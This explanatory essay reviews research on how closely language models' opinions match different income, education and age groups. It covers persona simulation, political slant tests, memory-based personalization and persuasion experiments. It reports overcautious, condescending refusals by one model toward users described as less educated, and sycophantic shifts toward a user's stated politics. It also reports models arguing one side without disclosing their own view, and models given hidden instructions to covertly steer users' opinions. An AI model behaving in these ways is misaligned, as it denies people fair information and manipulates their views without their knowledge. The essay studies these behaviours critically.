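In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on interviews and survey answers. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was given a person's demographic profile and had to predict whether their attitude to a topic was positive, neutral or negative. Training raised its accuracy from 37% to 57%. The improvement was especially large for people aged 76 or over, rural residents and people with low or middle incomes. This narrowed the gap between them and urban, college-educated and high-income people, for whom the untrained model had evidently been more accurate. But the attitudes came from 161 interviews, which can't have included many people over 76.

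The evidence on income is the most limited. Kambhatla and colleagues report scores by income on the World Values Survey, but only for prompts that name no group, because naming one had not reliably helped. Averaged over five models, the scores were 76.6 for people with low incomes, 74.6 for middle incomes and 76.2 for high incomes. The middle group scored lowest with every model, but never by much. The researchers suggest that people with middle incomes may have more varied opinions. These results give no evidence that models are especially bad at representing the poor, at least on this survey.

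### When the average is right

Even a model that had none of these problems and could always identify a group's most common answer could give a false picture of the people in the group. On the trust question, about a quarter of the high school group and 52% of the master's group gave the trusting answer. If a model gave every persona its group's most common answer, nobody in the high school group would trust others and everybody in the master's group would. The direction of the difference and each group's most common answer would be correct, but the gap would grow from 27 points to 100.

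Matching a group's spread of answers can also make a model worse at predicting individuals. If a quarter of the personas with a high school education said that most people can be trusted, they would match the group exactly. But if the model can't tell which individuals are the trusting ones, it would agree with a given person only about 63% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A model that always answered "can't be too careful" would agree with 75% of them, but it would portray the whole group as distrustful. A developer who chooses the model that predicts individuals most accurately may therefore end up with the one that stereotypes most.

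Suchecki and Florès built one persona from each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents in 28 countries. The prompt listed the person's country, age, years of education, feelings about their household income, and other circumstances, along with their ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini then took on each persona and answered 15 of the survey's questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion.

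The researchers used the real answers to estimate the typical answer for someone with each profile. The models' answers had a correlation of 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5 mini) with this typical answer, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, which is roughly the best that any prediction from these profiles could do, at least with the simple statistical method the researchers used. All 31 details together explained about 19% of the variation in people's answers, so even a perfect estimate of the typical answer would miss most of the differences between people.

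The profile accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5 mini's. Robbani found the opposite in Mistral 7B, where the identity made almost no difference. The newer models and the much richer profiles could both contribute to the contrast. Ratings of personal values accounted for about a third of what was predictable in real people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5 mini's.

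More detail in the prompt may therefore make a persona more predictable without making it more like the person. Repeating the question doesn't restore the missing variety either. When Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5 mini answer three times as each persona, its answers varied between runs only 12% as much as answers vary among real people with the same profile.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know how opinions divide within a group can ask a model for percentages, which Kambhatla and colleagues suggest may also reduce caricature. Imam, who asked for percentages throughout, warns that they can reinforce stereotypes if people read them as facts about individuals. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) that the center does not use AI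 to simulate public opinion.

A chatbot can't answer in percentages and stay in persona. A developer could have it draw each answer at random from the group's true distribution of opinions, so that the answers over a thousand conversations would reflect the group fairly. But each user would see only one answer, presented as what a retired person or someone who left school at 16 thinks.

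## How the differences appear in deployed chatbots

Most chatbot users ask a question without giving the chatbot a persona or a list of lettered options. They get several paragraphs back, often a set of considerations with no conclusion. Researchers can't compare such an answer directly with survey responses because it takes no position, but it may still fit one group's view of the subject better than another's.

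### Slant in an answer that takes no side

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about raising the retirement age. The answer begins with longer lives and the rising cost of pensions, then adds that many people enjoy working into their late sixties and that an extra year gives them time to save more. The last sentence mentions that some jobs are physically demanding. The answer links to a finance ministry and two economic institutes. Every statement in it may be true, and it recommends nothing.

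An office manager on a good salary would probably find this answer fair, but a roofer might not. It omits that poorer people tend to die younger and so draw a pension for fewer years. The roofer's main concern comes last, and the remark about saving assumes that readers have money left over. The sources are about public budgets, not the health of manual workers. If the roofer then asks whether the policy is unfair and the chatbot declines to discuss political opinions, the refusal disadvantages the roofer more than the office manager, who had no such question.

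Chatbot answers can omit arguments for one side of an issue. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes how a model from the Chinese company Alibaba responded when asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The model argued for abolition because execution gives nobody a second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Americans who read the answer rated it as left-leaning, though they may have been reacting more to its conclusion than to the missing arguments.

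Fewer studies examine which sources chatbots choose. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a test in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. All four routinely relied on foreign state-owned media. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure combines different problems. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which is a fault regardless of which group's opinions the answer matches.

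### Tests of answers to political questions

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six leading models political questions and checked whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as a conservative model, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% of its answers and presented both sides in all the others.

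A high share of two-sided answers isn't always good. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The Decoder also points out that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so a model that gave both sides equal space would mislead users.

Unlike the *Post*, which classified the arguments, three political scientists, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer at Stanford and Sean Westwood at Dartmouth, asked Americans to judge the slant of models' answers. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, and participants compared the answers head to head. Polarization Research Lab's announcement of a public dashboard of the results, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*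 (2025), reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. Readers perceived a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

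Perceived slant depends on the reader as well as the text, and Harrison reports Hall's caution that readers can see a correct answer as slanted or a wrong one as neutral. But Democrats and Republicans both saw a Democratic slant. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects readers' hostility to views they don't share, because Democrats had no obvious reason to see one where there was none.

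A larger test in Sweden, by contrast, found that no model clearly favoured one party and that most usually ended up near the middle. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 political issues. The tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and produced just over 148,000 texts, about three for each combination of model, task and issue. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal, then compared the results with the positions that Swedish parties took in the 2026 election campaign.

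The table compares what the four tests found for developers that appear in at least three of them.

| Developer | American readers, 2025 | *Washington Post*, June 2026 | Forum AI, May 2026 | Swedish issues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest left slant | 80% only left-leaning | Left, when biased | Mostly neutral |
| Google | About neutral | 7% only left-leaning | Left, when biased | Near the middle |
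| Anthropic | No result given | 43% only left-leaning | Left, when biased | Near the middle |
| DeepSeek | About neutral | 70% only left-leaning | Not tested | Near the middle |
| xAI | Second-strongest left slant | 40% only left-leaning | Mostly right, when biased | Unlike the others on migration, crime and gender |

Some of these results only appear to disagree. Forum AI's result for Gemini gives the direction of its biased answers, not how many there were, so it is compatible with the 7% in the next column. OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile. The tests used different versions of its models and asked them for different things. A model that argues one side when asked a direct question may write a balanced analysis when asked for an analysis. The tests also judge bias by different standards, since support for public healthcare is a left-wing position in the United States but probably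 close to the centre in Sweden. A model can also score near the centre overall by agreeing with the left on some issues and the right on others, as Aldahoul and colleagues found with survey questions.

### What party slant can tell us about income, education and age

All four tests measured party or left–right slant, and their main results don't show whether the answers suited readers of one income, education level or age better than another. Party is correlated with these traits, so party slant must give some information about them, but possibly very little.

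In the earlier invented example separating education from party, model A scored 0.20 higher with Democrats than with Republicans, but only 0.06 higher with postgraduates than with people with a high school education or less. A chatbot could therefore lean strongly toward one party and still be almost equally close to both education groups.

A measure of a chatbot's party leaning may mislead readers about which income group its answers are closest to. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. The *Post* counts such answers as left-leaning. If higher taxes on the wealthy are more popular with people who wouldn't pay them, the tax answer is closer to the views of people on low incomes. But in the 2023 survey comparison, OpenAI's feedback-tuned models leaned left and were closest to people on high incomes.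 Left-leaning answers about taxes and religion may suit different income groups, and a count that treats them alike hides any such difference.

A party test could completely miss the slant in the invented answer about retirement, which lies in whose working life it describes. The answer contains arguments for and against, and Democrats and Republicans with office jobs might both rate it as neutral. To detect the slant, researchers would have to ask raters about their income or occupation and compare the ratings, or list the arguments that people in each group consider important and count how many appear in the answer.

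Some evidence suggests that grouping raters by age would matter. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain hold ordinary conversations with 28 models and rate them. Their preferences differed more by age than by any other demographic trait, and a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. Participants rated the models in general rather than the opinions the models expressed, so older people may just prefer a different style or length of answer.

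### How a chatbot learns about its user

Deployed chatbots increasingly adapt to the person asking, so users don't all receive answers from the same distribution. ChatGPT lets users describe themselves in custom instructions, and its memory carries details from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can store a detail when a user asks it to, or without being asked when the model identifies the detail as useful.

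A detail that a chatbot remembers about a user affects its answers in much the same way as anything else in the prompt. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built two simple versions of this kind of memory at Google DeepMind for a trial with 992 people. In one, software summarized each day's conversation and added the accumulated summaries to the model's instructions the next day. In the other, a model turned a participant's answers to a long questionnaire about their background, personality and habits into a written description, which was in the instructions from the start. Both methods changed only the model's instructions. The participants discussed relationships for five days, so the trial doesn't show how such a description would affect an answer about pensions or immigration.

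Models can infer a user's traits even when the user doesn't state them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. Some mention things stereotypically associated with a group, such as going to the mall (teenagers) or friends' jokes about laziness (people of low socio-economic status). The researchers used the models' internal activations, among other methods, to determine which group each model had assigned the user to.

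All three models tested, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, drew conclusions about users from stereotypes. Hobbies and food were weaker clues to age and status than to gender and race. When users stated their status outright, the models still rated that status as more likely after six further exchanges on neutral subjects in at least 99% of conversations. For age, the figure was about 90%.

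*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) finds that models can reliably identify people's political alignment from forum posts that aren't about politics, and do so more accurately when they combine several posts by the same person. A chatbot whose memory spans months of conversations with a user has a lot of similar material to draw on.

### An audit of real ChatGPT accounts

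A model that can guess a user's politics won't necessarily act on the guess. The best test in real accounts comes from a Princeton University team, which recruited 160 American ChatGPT users for the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the preliminary results. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They told the researchers about their politics, ChatGPT use and demographic traits, and the researchers did not share this information with ChatGPT.

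Each participant installed a browser extension that put every question to ChatGPT four times through their own account. Two of the four runs used memory and two did not. Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue. Others asked how the president's tariffs had affected the country, what was new in the local election, or whom to vote for, given a main concern that the question named.

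Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (most favourable to the Democratic side) to +3 (most favourable to the Republican side). Each model rated all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory. If a model had a constant political bias, it would shift all four ratings equally and leave the differences between them unchanged.

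ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from random variation. They measured the average distance between answers with memory on and answers with memory off, then subtracted the average distance between two answers with the same memory setting. Suppose a user's answers score −1 and −2 with memory on, and 0 and 1 with memory off. The four on–off pairs differ by 2 points on average. Two answers with the same setting differ by 1 point, so memory accounts for the remaining point.

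In the audit, the effect averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or about 0.08 points. Chance would produce a shift that large less than one time in 20.

The average change is small, but individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs, turning memory on moved the score from −1.5 to 0, which was both neutral and closer to the user's party. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and some of each change may be random variation.

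When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT almost never told people outright how to vote. The judges found a recommendation in 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attribute the shift to what the answers emphasized. A user would have trouble noticing this without comparing the answer to the one the same account would have received with memory off.

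The audit may understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access a person's full name, approximate location and records of how they use the service, so the comparison answers were still somewhat personalized.

The main findings show the shift by party, not by age, education or income. The team collected demographic data, but 160 people are probably too few to detect differences between those groups. Suppose that 60% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans (invented figures). If Democrats' answers move 0.10 standard deviations to the left and Republicans' move 0.10 to the right, the average for graduates moves 0.02 to the left and the average for non-graduates 0.01 to the right. A difference of 0.03 would be very hard to detect in a sample of this size. The difference would be larger only if ChatGPT also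 adapted to education or age directly.

### When users state their politics

Models change their answers far more when a user states a political identity. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 Pew questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

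The study suggests that the progressive label had less effect than the conservative one because the models already assumed that the person asking leaned left. When asked which option the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time when they had no information about the person, 87% when the person was labeled progressive, and 19% when the person was labeled conservative.

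Several differences could explain the contrast with the Princeton audit. In this experiment, the asker stated an identity immediately before asking for the model's view. Most of the Princeton questions asked for information, and any clues to the user's politics were mixed in with other memories. The audit also used a newer version of ChatGPT. These results don't show how chatbots would respond if users stated their age or schooling instead, which are weaker clues to the answer they would like.

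*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* falls between the two designs. It created accounts for two invented ChatGPT users who took opposite positions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes but never named a party. ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, received these positions through its memory or as custom instructions and answered eight questions on other subjects. Its answers mentioned the economy and local matters more often for the user with Republican positions, and democracy and global matters more often for the user with Democratic positions. The paper acknowledges that random variation contributes to such differences, and with so few questions it is hard to tell how much.

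ChatGPT's memory also worked unpredictably. Stating each position up to ten times did not make it save anything. After an eight-message discussion, it saved the first user's support for abortion rights, and then saved that user's views on guns and diversity programmes at the first mention. On the other account, it saved nothing from eleven messages in favour of gun rights. Two users with equally strong opinions could therefore get different amounts of personalization without knowing it.

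### Does a chatbot answer differently by age, education or income?

Kearney and colleagues ran the closest experiment on age, which found that older users got more conservative answers to factual questions. The researchers took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They ended each with one of 132 politically charged questions, such as whether gun control reduces mass shootings, and measured the probabilities that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to "yes" and "no". Since the wording of each question stayed the same, any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

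In some of the conversations, participants had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial topic. If older participants expressed more conservative opinions, the models may have been responding to those opinions rather than to signs of age. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for gender, ethnicity and the type of conversation, but not for the views participants expressed. The outcome for an older user is the same either way, but a developer who wanted to prevent it would need to know whether to make the model ignore signs of age or stop it from agreeing with people.

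The same experiment covered education, but the researchers list only age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region as traits to which the models were especially sensitive. The conversations came with no information about income.

The clearest results on education date from 2024 and concern accuracy and refusals. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, researchers placed a short biography of the user before questions with known correct answers. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and weak English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B refused less than 2% of questions from such users. The researchers also read the refusals, and judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than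 1% for highly educated users.

Claude refused to answer some users' questions on topics including nuclear power, weapons, women's health and the attacks of 11 September 2001, but answered the same questions for other users. A model that withholds information about contested subjects from people with little schooling gives them a different picture of those subjects, even if its opinions stay the same. But the biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and the models are several generations old.

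No comparable experiment has shown a current chatbot changing its answer to a contested question because of a user's income. Small models do infer a user's socio-economic status, and larger ones adapt to a user's politics. The Princeton design, with more participants, could test whether a chatbot combines the two behaviours, for example by playing down the case for higher taxes when a user mentions a second home.

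### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The importance of these differences to a group depends partly on how often its members ask chatbots for more than practical help. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 64% used them very often for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts. Almost a third used them for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. A quarter at least occasionally had what Enock and Margetts call deep and meaningful conversations, on subjects such as religion, morality or politics.

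Younger adults were more likely to use chatbots for every kind of activity in the survey. People with more education were more likely to use them for practical purposes, but not for social ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, graduates will encounter a chatbot's assumptions mostly in drafts and summaries, while young people will also encounter them in conversations about their own lives. A chatbot with memory can store more personal details from those conversations, so the answers young people get may also be the most personalized.

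The survey probably overstates how many people use chatbots. Its participants matched the population by age, gender and region, but they came from an online panel and 59% had a degree. Among them, 93% had used a chatbot, while Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of the British public had used one and 35% used one weekly. This problem affects the totals more than the comparison between more and less educated users, although people with little schooling who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology.

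Estimates of political use vary even more. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections, depending on the question's wording. In Britain, 63–70% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat to be accurate on subjects such as elections, climate change and public services, though they trusted experts and online search more. The British survey recorded employment but not income, so it can't show whether richer and poorer people ask chatbots different questions.

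## The argument for showing these differences without judging them

The OpinionQA study found that base models leaned towards the opinions of poorer and less educated people, and newer models towards those of richer and more educated people. "We're not saying whether either is good or bad here," Shibani Santurkar, the study's first author, told Stanford HAI in May 2023. But she thought it important to "provide visibility to both developers and users that such biases exist".

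Santurkar and colleagues likewise describe OpinionQA as a probe, which developers can use to understand their models and users can use to "identify and flag representation failures". They warn against treating it as a benchmark, a test on which developers compete for the highest score, because whether a result is desirable depends on the application. The maker of a homework helper could want different results from the maker of a tool for rehearsing debates.

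Neither the interview nor the paper sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Models' answers are closer to the opinions of some groups than to those of others.
2. People can't see this from ordinary use.
3. It can affect how satisfied users are, or what they come to think.
4. There is no agreed standard for whose opinions a model should match.
5. Publishing the measurements helps people decide what to do, even without such a standard.

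### Whether the lean is real

A skew on a single question is almost unavoidable, so the argument depends on one that persists across many questions. The doubts about measurement matter here because near-random answers can also match some groups' opinions better than others'.

These doubts are reasons not to publish a score on its own, but a developer could still publish one with the information readers need to interpret it. For example, showing the score of a model that answers at random beside the real model's would let readers see how much of a ranking reflects opinions. The evidence for the political lean of feedback-tuned models is firm enough to publish, but developers have little to show users about income and education besides the 2023 results.

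### Whether users could notice it themselves

People can recognise slant when they compare two models' answers. In the Polarization Research Lab's study, which asked participants to make that comparison, Democrats as well as Republicans found most models' answers left-leaning. Someone who uses only one chatbot has nothing to compare with its answers.

Aldahoul and colleagues show how much a person who uses only one model might miss. They took political questions that people had asked older versions of ChatGPT and put them to models from five other companies. Three further models then judged the answers to 883 of these questions, and classed 81% of ChatGPT's original answers as neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones by 6 percentage points for ChatGPT and by 24 for Mistral Large 3. On economic inequality and criminal justice, ChatGPT had typically given a neutral answer where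 most of the others gave a liberal one.

A user could also ask the chatbot for its position, but few will think to if nothing in the conversation suggests that it has one. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 questions with no correct answer, ranging from student debt to whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands. They made each model choose between two answers six times and treated its usual choice as its position. Then, in a new conversation, a user mentioned leaning towards one answer and asked for help thinking the question through.

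When the user leaned against the model's position, 46% of replies criticized the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view of its own.

The models were more restrained on public policy than on moral dilemmas, but restraint can be just as hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies on policy, so a user reading those replies would have had trouble telling the two models apart. When Pradhan and colleagues forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

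Even if a chatbot were completely candid, a user could learn that it favours a policy but not whether that puts it closer to people earning over $100,000 or under $30,000, unless someone had compared its answers with a survey. This is the best support for the claim that ordinary use doesn't reveal the differences.

### Effects on what people think

In their policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumes people rely significantly on chatbots' answers to subjective questions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether those answers change people's opinions. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported four policy proposals, one each on guns, immigration, policing and taxes. Before most of their answers, participants discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes. For comparison, they answered some questions without a conversation, or after talking to a model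 told to present both sides.

For each topic, the researchers chose models whose survey answers had been especially liberal or conservative. In some conversations, the model had hidden instructions to argue for its side. In others, its instructions were only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

On average, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the side the model's survey answers had favoured. This movement came from conversations in which the model was instructed to argue a side, which moved people 10.6 points more than natural conversations did. The researchers detected no effect in natural conversations, where the estimate was −0.2 points and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. The 3.5-point average is a poor guide to everyday use because it depends on how many conversations the researchers chose to steer.

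Across all the conversations, persuasion was strongest on taxes, where people's interests depend on their income. The researchers also tested whether six traits, such as trust in language models and interest in politics, made people easier to persuade, but the six did not include income, education or age.

Deliberate slant may also have little effect if the chatbot has to wait for a suitable moment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version looked for natural openings to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Opinions in this group moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued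 the case. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the first group, which could easily be chance, and by about 21 points in the second.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned.

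Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a model's default lean does little to change its users' politics. Defenders of visibility can reply that the premise is only that it *can* affect them. The persuasive models in the first experiment were ordinary ones with added instructions, so a company or government could make a similar change without users knowing. Regular published measurements would give outsiders some chance of noticing. A default lean might also affect a model's answers on every contested subject a user raises, whereas the eight-week experiment covered only one. But nobody has shown that many small influences add up, and that experiment's weekly results showed no clear sign of an effect growing over time.

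People sometimes change their minds in natural conversations with chatbots. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), Americans discussed policy with one of six models that had not been told to persuade anyone. About 44% of them said the conversation had changed their views, and the changes were similar across the six models.

One explanation for all these results is that people respond to facts and arguments found in most models' answers, rather than to a particular model's slant. If so, comparing models with one another could miss a slant they all share, and finding it would require comparing them with people.

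### Effects on satisfaction

Users might also be less satisfied with a model whose answers suit other people better. The best evidence that groups want different things comes from HUMAINE, Prolific's study of how people rate chatbots, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models and picked the one they preferred. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

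Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. A company that relied on young people's ratings could easily choose a model that older people like less.

It is unclear whether opinions influenced these preferences. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sport and technology. Participants called it a tie 65% of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues didn't sort participants by education or income, so age may not be the trait that matters most.

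### Rival standards

Santurkar's refusal to say which lean is better is understandable, because there are at least four serious proposals for what a model's opinions should be.

One option is for a model to match the public. If 60% of people support a policy, the model should give the supporting answer 60% of the time. This counts everyone's opinion equally, and surveys make it easy to check. Santurkar and colleagues object that exactly matching the US population may not be desirable, because the model may also replicate people's biases. It is also unclear which public a chatbot with users in many countries should match. And a group whose views are far from the average would be just as far from the model's views.

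Another argument is based on neutrality, meaning that a model favours no political viewpoint. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief, argues that true neutrality is impossible but developers can approximate it. A moderate answer is still a political position, and what looks neutral to one person may look biased to another. The case for trying anyway is that neutrality lets people make up their own minds, and that it is often hard to know which view is best.

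*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the brief, lists eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, a model could refuse, offer related information without taking a position, present every reasonable view, or take a position and label it as slanted. Each has a drawback. Refusing can keep people from information they need, such as what their rights are. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, offering related information such as the current share may seem to recommend it. Presenting every reasonable view means deciding which views are reasonable, and can make weak ones look as credible as strong ones.

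Two of the eight techniques are forms of transparency, one for single answers and one for whole systems. Fisher and colleagues rate both as good for clarity and for users' control over what they read, but not for fairness or safety. On their account, showing people a model's slant is one imperfect approach to neutrality, and it does not remove the slant.

A third proposal, deliberation, uses what people conclude after careful discussion as the standard. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues compared how opinions on 65 proposals changed after deliberative polls and after conversations with chatbots. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both cases, but only the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats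 and Republicans.

This standard is appealing because people who disagree about taxes might still agree on a fair way to discuss them. Hewitt and colleagues apply it to a model's influence on its users, but a developer could also compare a model's own answers with opinions after deliberation. The standard has practical limits, since someone has to write the briefing materials and results go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because too much had changed since the last poll. They also advise against training models to match the polls.

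Finally, a model could follow the experts where a question has a factual answer. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used the consensus among academic economists to identify six economic misconceptions, including the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Expert knowledge is the obvious guide to what a policy would do, but it can't settle how much weight to give the people who would lose from it. A model that follows experts will also probably agree more with educated people, who are more likely to have learned what the experts think.

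### Three questions with the same score

The lack of an agreed standard matters more for some questions than for others. This table uses invented figures to show how often a model and two groups answer "yes" to three questions.

| Question | Model | Closer group | Further group | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should taxes rise on incomes above $400,000? | 53% | Income $100,000 or more: 60% | Income under $30,000: 72% | 0.93 and 0.81 |
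| Do the benefits of the measles vaccine outweigh its risks? | 99% | Degree: 92% | No degree: 80% | 0.93 and 0.81 |
| Should chatbots remember past conversations by default? | 57% | Aged 18–29: 50% | Aged 65 or over: 38% | 0.93 and 0.81 |

With two possible answers, the representativeness score is one minus the difference between the model's share for either answer and the group's. The model has a skew of 0.12 on all three questions, so a published list of scores would make the questions look alike.

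Withholding a verdict works best for the tax question. The two groups would gain or lose different amounts, and they may have different ideas of what is fair. Economists can estimate how much the tax would raise, but they can't settle who deserves to keep the money. A developer who wanted to match the public would move the model towards the national figure. One who wanted neutrality would have it present the arguments for and against the tax, and one who trusted deliberation would look for a poll on tax reform. All three choices are defensible, and each developer would need to know about the skew first.

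The vaccine question is different because it has a correct answer. The benefits of the measles vaccine far outweigh its risks, so a model that nearly always answers "yes" is right. To be equally close to both groups, the model would have to answer "yes" only 86% of the time, and about one user in seven would get a false answer about a child's health. On this question, the model is closer to one group because it is accurate, and declining to judge that difference would be a mistake.

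Whether schools should require the measles vaccine is partly a question of values. Experts can estimate how many cases a requirement would prevent, but people can reasonably disagree about how much say parents should have. Anyone who publishes scores by education should therefore report factual questions separately. Otherwise, a developer might reduce a skew by making the model less accurate.

Neither age group is mistaken about how much it minds a chatbot keeping its conversations. A developer has less need to decide whose opinion the model should match on privacy, because each person can have a different setting. The chatbot could explain what it stores and let users choose.

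The developer may also have a stake in the answer, since users who accept chatbot memory may be worth more to the company. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that influence may be especially concerning when it materially benefits the model's developer. A lean towards "yes" could deserve criticism for that reason, even though agreeing with young people is not wrong in itself.

### What people do with the information

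Evidence is mixed on whether visibility protects users from influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants who saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, support rose by 13.1 points, even though 98% of them remembered the label. But disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade participants reduced its effect.

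More specific warnings don't always work either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot. Those warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it less and thought it less objective, but the warning did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The researchers conclude that such warnings "may offer a false sense of protection".

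DiGiuseppe and Robison found a warning that did reduce influence, but with a drawback. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, which ChatGPT tried to correct. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning, which also showed OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw this version also wrote more and argued more.

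The warning therefore made people more resistant to corrections that most academic economists would endorse. Similarly, people on low incomes who learn that a chatbot's opinions resemble those of the rich may be less inclined to believe it when it correctly explains how a tax credit works.

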